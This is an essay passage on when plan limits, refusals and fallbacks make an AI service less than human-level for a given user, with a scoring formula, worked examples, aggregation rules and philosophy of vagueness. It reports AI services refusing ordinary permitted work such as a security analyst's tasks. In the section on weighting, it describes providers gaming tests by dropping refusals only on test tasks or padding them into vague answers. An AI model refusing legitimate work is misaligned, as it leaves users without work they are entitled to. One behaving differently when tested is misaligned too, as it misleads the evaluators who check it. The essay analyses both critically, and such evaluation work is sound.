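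The plan also determines which models a user gets and how fast they run. OpenAI launched the GPT-6.2 models in ChatGPT's work and programming tools for Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers. Mynavi News does not list the free plan. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* describes an "Ultrafast" mode that produces tokens up to 4.5 times as fast but uses up the quota sooner. Pro subscribers who pay $200 a month can use it with Sol, and those who pay $500 can use it with both Sol and Astra. Large organisations can also use it with both if their administrators approve.

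OpenAI acknowledges that its cheaper models are not full substitutes for Astra. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* recommends Astra for "the most demanding and important projects". A student on a free plan and a consultant who pays $500 a month may both say they use GPT-6, but they could get very different work from it.

A provider may refuse accounts from certain countries, set a minimum age or ask for proof of identity, so someone who can afford the fee may still be unable to use the system. Anyone who claims that "the public" can use a human-level system should therefore name the country, the date and the plan, just as a tester names the model and the harness.

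### Models that no provider can withdraw

An open-weight model is one whose trained network anyone can download. Once many people have copies, the developer can't suspend or retire them, raise their price, or add safeguards to them. The public will therefore keep access to at least the level of ability these models have, whatever the large companies decide.

That minimum is about four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. If a closed model became human-level in January and the lag held, the public could expect an open-weight equivalent in about May. If every provider withdrew its best model tomorrow, users would lose roughly four months of progress. The estimate is an average, so the lag could be much longer for some kinds of work.

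The level will keep rising only if developers continue to publish strong models. The eight models in TecAdmin's list for November came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and none can be downloaded. Prizes give developers some reason to share. The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund launched in 2023, offers $5 million for the first AI that reaches the IMO gold standard in a competition the fund has approved. Winners must follow its rules on public sharing to collect the money. Yudkowsky disliked much the same condition, but it makes more sense here because the fund exists to produce a public model, not to find out what AI can do.

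People who can download a model can't necessarily run it. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A high-end graphics card for a home computer holds around 32 gigabytes, so holding the model would take about 32 cards. Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut that to about 16, usually with some loss of quality. A university or a medium-sized company could afford the equipment, but hardly any household could.

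Ordinary users can instead pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model for them. They depend on that company's prices, limits and rules, much as they would with a closed model. But if the host drops the model or doubles the price, another host can offer the same model. An Anthropic customer who lost access to Fable 5 in June could only wait or switch to a different model.

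## When do restrictions make a model less than human-level for its user?

Restrictions make a model less than human-level for its user when they lower its performance on her tasks below that of a person she could hire. Suppose that without restrictions the model does 82% of her tasks well, and the person does 75%. If refusals, fallbacks and usage limits lower the model's share by more than seven percentage points, the person becomes the better choice. How much they lower it depends largely on her job.

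### What the user gets

Let a be the share of a user's tasks that her plan covers. Each kind of task has a weight w, its share of her work, and the weights add up to 1. For each kind, r is the chance that the service refuses, f is the chance that it falls back to a weaker model, p is the main model's success rate and q is the weaker model's. The share of her work that the service does well is

a × Σ w[(1 − r − f)p + fq],

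where Σ means adding up over all kinds of task.

The formula is a simplification, and the numbers below are invented to show how it works. Suppose a tester collects 200 of a user's tasks and finds that a competent remote worker does 75% of them to the required standard. The main model succeeds on 82% of the tasks it handles, and the weaker model on 60%.

| User | Refused | Handed to the weaker model | Done well |
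|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 4% | 6% | 77.4% |
| Office worker whose plan covers 90% of her tasks | 4% | 6% | 69.7% |
| Security analyst | 30% | 20% | 53% |

The service does 77.4% of the office worker's tasks well (0.90 × 82% + 0.06 × 60%), or about 155 tasks, compared with the person's 150. If her plan covers only 90% of her tasks, this falls to about 139. Even if she could predict every refusal and fallback and kept those tasks for herself, the service would do only 180 × 0.82 ≈ 148 tasks well. To match the person, her plan would have to cover about 97% of her work. A human assistant also has limited hours, so the comparison is fair only if both have the same budget.

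The security analyst gets 0.50 × 82% + 0.20 × 60% = 53%, or 106 tasks. Even if both models were perfect, the service would still refuse 30% of her tasks, so she could never get more than 70%.

Each refusal reduces the model's lead over the person much more than each fallback to the weaker model does. If the service never refused, it could hand almost a third of the office worker's tasks to the weaker model and still match the person, but it could refuse only about 8.5% of them even if it never fell back.

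The formula counts a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad, but a wrong answer can be worse because the user may rely on it. It also assumes that the main model would have done as well on the restricted tasks as on the others. If the model would have failed most of the tasks it refused, the user loses less from the refusals than the formula implies.

### Tasks that a person would also decline

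Suppose a competent human would decline 30 of the analyst's 60 refused tasks, perhaps because the analyst can't show that the client gave permission. If the tester drops those 30, the service has done 106 of 170 tasks well, or 62%. This score is fairer to the service but still well below 75%.

The tester has to measure the person on the same 170 tasks. If the original 75% counted the person's 30 refusals as failures, the person did 150 of the remaining 170 tasks well, or 88%, and the gap in number of tasks is unchanged.

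With the bar at 75%, the service would pass only if the tester left at least 59 of the 60 refused tasks out of the score. Leaving them out would raise the score a great deal, but the analyst would still have the same 106 finished tasks.

### Which users have to pass?

The same service is human-level for the office worker but not for the analyst. Calling it human-level for "users" in general requires a rule for combining the two results.

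The simplest rule is to average over all users. If 95% of users are office workers and 5% are analysts, the average is 0.95 × 77.4% + 0.05 × 53% = 76.2%, and the service passes. That result is wrong for the analysts, who would be much better off with a person. Analysts would have to make up almost 10% of users before the average fell below 75%.

An average can also rise because badly served customers leave. With 85 office workers and 15 analysts, the average is 73.7%. If ten of the analysts cancel their subscriptions, it rises to 76.0%, although the service is no better for anyone. A tester can avoid this by sampling from the whole workforce instead of the provider's customers.

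Another rule requires the service to reach the bar in every occupation. This protects the analysts, but it can fail a service that is good enough for everyone. Suppose the service's true success rate is 82% in each of 44 occupations, the number in GDPval, and the tester tries 20 tasks in each. The service then has about a 14% chance of scoring below the 75% bar in any given occupation, and over a 99% chance of doing so in at least one of the 44. Larger samples would make such failures less likely, but one tiny occupation could still decide the verdict for millions of other people.

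There are also rules between the average and the minimum. For n scores x₁ to xₙ and an exponent m, a generalised mean is

[(x₁^m + … + xₙ^m) / n]^(1/m).

The lower the exponent, the less a high score can make up for a low one. Suppose half of the analyst's tasks are writing reports, which the service does without restrictions, so she gets 82%. The other half are security tests. The service refuses 60% of these and delivers the other 40%, so she gets 0.40 × 60% = 24%.

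| Rule | Exponent | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 53% |
| Geometric mean | 0 (as a limit) | 44% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 37% |
| Minimum | −∞ (as a limit) | 24% |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies these means to a system's separate abilities, where an ordinary average can hide a missing one. The paper finds the minimum often impractical because it changes only when the weakest score improves, and even the harmonic mean can fall almost to zero when scores are uneven. It proposes combining the results over a range of exponents into one number, which avoids choosing a single exponent but still requires choosing the range.

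A tester could instead excuse every refusal that a competent professional would also make. This rule rightly excuses a refusal to forge references, but it fails when professionals would refer the client to someone else. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a service 60 tax questions. Most solicitors would decline them and recommend a tax adviser, who would answer. If the service just refuses, the rule excuses it because solicitors would also decline, even though the shopkeeper still has no answers.

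The last rule is to check whether a person hired remotely would serve the user better. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, similarly reads OpenAI's definition as requiring that people would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job. He also points out that employers hire specialists rather than random people, so the AI has to compete with a specialist. The rule has the advantage of covering refusals, speed, price and quality in one comparison.

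This rule can set too low a bar for a service whose users have little money. Suppose a student has 50 tasks and $20, enough to pay a freelancer for three of them. A machine that does ten of the 50 well is better for her than the freelancer, but a success rate of 20% is hardly human-level. The comparison should assume a budget large enough to pay a person to do the whole job.

With that condition, the hired-person rule is the best of these rules for a claim about ordinary users, because it compares the service with what they would otherwise buy. Testers should apply it to each occupation separately and publish all the results. A provider could then say that its service is human-level for office workers without claiming the same for security analysts.

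### Whose weights?

Even for one occupation, the result depends on how the tester weights the tasks. Counting tasks gives the analyst's reports and security tests equal weight, for a score of 53%. If reports took up 90% of her hours, weighting by time would give 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 24% = 76.2%, and the service would pass. But her clients may be paying mainly for the tests, in which case weighting by value would lower the score. The service passes only if the tests have a weight of about 12% or less.

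There is no neutral way to choose between weighting tasks by hours and weighting them by value. An employer who wants to reduce the payroll cares about hours, while a client cares more about value. A provider would have reason to prefer whichever weights let its model pass.

Once a threshold affects sales or regulation, providers also have a reason to change the service to suit the test. Aguilera Briones cites research on how measuring something changes it, including studies of how rankings affect the organisations ranked. In the analyst's case, a provider could remove refusals on the 200 test tasks but keep them for similar work. It could also replace refusals with long, vague answers that a careless grader might accept. Fresh tasks and expert graders would make both tricks harder, but the tester would have to keep changing the test, which would make results harder to compare over time.

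### One more refusal

Even if everyone agrees on the tasks and weights, small increases in refusals can add up to make a service less than human-level, though it may seem absurd that one extra refusal could do so. Suppose a service that refuses 4% of requests is human-level for the office worker. If refusing another 0.01% of requests never changes that, the service is still human-level at 4.01%, at 4.02%, and so on. After 9,600 such steps, it would count as human-level while refusing every request.

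This is a version of the sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, which implies that no amount of wheat makes a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for such an argument: the cases are ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighbouring cases differ only slightly, and the word applies to the first case but not to the last.

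A numerical bar breaks the chain at a specific refusal rate. If the fallback rate stays at 6%, the office worker's service drops below a 75% bar when its refusal rate passes about 6.9%. That limit would be 8.1% with a bar of 74% and 5.7% with a bar of 76%. The ordinary meaning of "human-level" doesn't determine which bar is right, and philosophers disagree about why.

On the epistemic view, vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know, so one particular refusal would end the service's human-level status. Timothy Williamson argues that the way speakers use a word fixes its boundary, but we can't know all the facts about that use or how they determine the boundary. This view preserves ordinary logic, in which every claim is either true or false, but even its defenders admit that it is hard to believe. Testers also can't use a boundary that no test could find.

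The tester is also unsure of the true success rate. With 200 tasks, the office worker's score of 77.4% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the true rate could easily be below 75%. The tester would need nearly 1,200 tasks to be reasonably confident that the service was above that bar. On the epistemic view, though, even with a more exact success rate, the tester still wouldn't know where "human-level" begins.

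Supervaluationists hold that a vague claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. Suppose any bar from 70% to 80% is acceptable. Then the unrestricted model is human-level at 82%, and the analyst's service is not at 53%. The office worker's 77.4% meets some acceptable bars but not others, so the claim that the model is human-level for that worker is neither true nor false. Oddly, this view also implies that an exact cut-off exists, even though it isn't true of any particular number that it is the cut-off.

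The range of acceptable bars is also vague. The office worker with the limited plan gets 69.7%, just outside the range, but few people would insist that 70% is acceptable and 69% isn't. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this higher-order vagueness, because "borderline case" itself has borderline cases. The edges of a zone marked "unclear" are therefore vague too.

Degree theories allow claims to be partly true. "This service is human-level" could become slightly less true with each refusal, which fits the smooth decline in the formula. Critics ask what justifies a particular degree, such as 0.8. They also note that some cases can't be ranked, such as two reddish patches with different hues and brightness. A fast service that often refuses and a slow one that rarely does may be equally hard to rank.

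Contextualists argue that the boundary moves with the conversation. When people compare a service that refuses 6.9% of requests with one that refuses 7.0%, they treat both the same way, and each such comparison seems right on its own. The mistake is to combine all the comparisons as if the context had never changed. One objection is that this explains how people behave as they go through the series, while the paradox is about the series itself.

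None of these replies gives a tester a reason to prefer 75% to 74%. According to the epistemic theory, we cannot know where the exact line is, and the other theories allow more than one reasonable choice, so anyone who needs a threshold has to choose one that suits their purpose.

### A target that blurs up close

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that the ambiguity grows as the target gets nearer. In the example, suppose people's bars for "human-level" range from 60% to 90% of a user's work done well. They would all agree that a service at 20% isn't human-level and that one at 95% is. At 77.4% they would disagree, even though they agree about everything the service can do.

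Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, describes AGI in a 2026 essay as a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. When AI was far from all of them, people could use the term and understand one another. She thinks the best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Because AI is far better at some things than others, years could separate the first definition it meets from the last. If it had improved evenly across all abilities, it might have met them all at about the same time.

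Restrictions could keep a service inside the cloud even if the model keeps improving. The office worker's score will rise above everyone's bar once the models are good enough, if the refusal rate stays at 4%. The analyst's score can't rise above 70% unless the provider changes its policy or finds a better way to check who she is.

Toner concludes that people should stop using the term AGI and name specific milestones instead. This is good advice for anyone comparing subscriptions, since "does 53% of a security analyst's tasks well" is more useful than a yes or no. It is harder to follow when a contract or law has to treat services differently above and below a threshold.

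AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further and argues that a company's declaration that it has built AGI is "not an actionable event", whatever definition it uses. That seems right about the technology, because an announcement doesn't change what a system can do. But the essay overlooks contracts whose terms depend on a declaration. When it appeared, after the release of OpenAI's model o3, Microsoft could still have lost its rights to new technology if OpenAI had declared AGI.

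### What "The Relativity of AGI" claims to prove

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar raises a different, mathematical doubt about thresholds. He defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, learning, transfer of skills, robustness and obedience to constraints. Whether a system meets them depends on the set of tasks, how often each comes up, the scoring method, and the budget of time, computing and other resources. Majumdar claims to prove that nobody can say whether a system is AGI without specifying these, and that no computer program can certify AGI correctly in every case.

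The condition on constraints is relevant to refusals because it requires a system to do tasks well while staying within the rules. If the definition allows failure on 25% of tasks and rule-breaking on 1%, the system must do at least 74% of tasks both well and within the rules. A system that refused everything would never break a rule but would fail for lack of breadth.

The proof that AGI is relative uses a system that does one task well and another badly. The system passes a test made up only of the first task and fails a test made up only of the second. A related theorem shows that, for any finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average across all possible mixes is its score on its worst task. For the analyst, the lowest average would be 24%, on a job made up entirely of security tests. Requiring a system to pass on every mix is therefore the same as applying the minimum rule to single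 tasks.

These results are correct but modest, because they assume the mix of tasks can change without limit. An employer usually knows roughly what a bookkeeper does, and no bookkeeper's job consists of a single task.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI, but his proof shows less. It adds tasks that the system fails until they make up more of the mix than the definition tolerates. If the definition tolerates 25% failures, the change must exceed 25%.

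A smaller change can be enough for a system that already fails often. If d is the tolerated failure rate and e is the current one, failing tasks have to replace more than

(d − e) / (1 − e)

of the mix. The office worker's service fails on 22.6% of tasks, so a change of about 3% would push it over a limit of 25%. A service that failed on only 10% could absorb a change of almost 17%. A small change is therefore dangerous only to a system that is already close to the line, and a tester can allow for this by requiring a safety margin.

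The certification theorem depends on Rice's theorem. Under that 1953 result, if some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property. Majumdar assumes that AI systems have finite descriptions, that being AGI depends only on behaviour, and that the certifier must never make a mistake. He concludes that no AI system can reliably certify itself either.

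A practical test doesn't need a certifier like that, because the tester wants to know about one service and can accept a margin of error. Rice's theorem also concerns programs that may run forever, but the analyst's 200 tasks have deadlines, so a tester can run the service on all of them and count the successes. Majumdar's definition includes time limits too, but he doesn't explain in his proof why the theorem should still apply when both the tasks and the time are limited.

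So the paper gives no reason to reject a threshold of 75% on a stated sample of tasks. Its best-supported conclusion is that a threshold must be stated with its tasks, scoring rule and budget. Majumdar accepts that the term "AGI" can describe competence relative to these choices, and objects only to using it without specifying them.

### Lines through vague terms

A service that does 53% of the analyst's work is clearly not as good as a person who does 75%, even if nobody can say exactly where "as good" begins. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* uses the name "line-drawing fallacy" for the common argument that two things don't really differ if nobody can draw a definite line between them. Some things are clearly red, for example, even though orange shades into red without a clear boundary.

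When a decision needs an exact cutoff, people can define a vague term more precisely. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called deliberately replacing an everyday concept with a more precise one "explication". According to Aguilera Briones, the new concept has to be fit for a purpose, so we can ask whether it works without asking whether it captures what the word really meant.

Legal adulthood is a familiar example. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people for crimes they committed before turning 18. It acknowledged that young people don't suddenly become mature on their 18th birthdays, and that some younger people are more mature than some adults will ever be. But it concluded that "a line must be drawn", and moved it to 18 from 16, where an earlier decision had set it.

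The line can also vary with the purpose. The court's appendices list a voting age of 18 in Alabama, Nebraska, Mississippi and Missouri, but at that time jurors had to be at least 19 in Alabama and Nebraska and 21 in Mississippi and Missouri. Setting these ages doesn't require deciding when adulthood truly begins. A company could likewise require 75% from a service that drafts routine letters and 95% from one that files tax returns.

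Human performance is a sensible place to look for such a line. Todd accepts that any cut-off on a continuous scale is arbitrary, but thinks the human level is a natural choice. His reason is that a system with a narrower range of abilities than people is a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that can do almost everything people can do is more like an addition to the workforce. For the office worker's employer, the practical change comes when the service can take over a job that would otherwise need a person.

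A score for human-level AI is harder to verify than a person's age, which a birth certificate can prove, and easier to inflate, because a model can be trained for the test. An AI service's score also depends on the sampled tasks, the human graders and the provider's current policy on refusals. A buyer who relies on such a score should therefore put the tasks and the grading rule in the contract, and test again whenever the provider changes the model or its safeguards.
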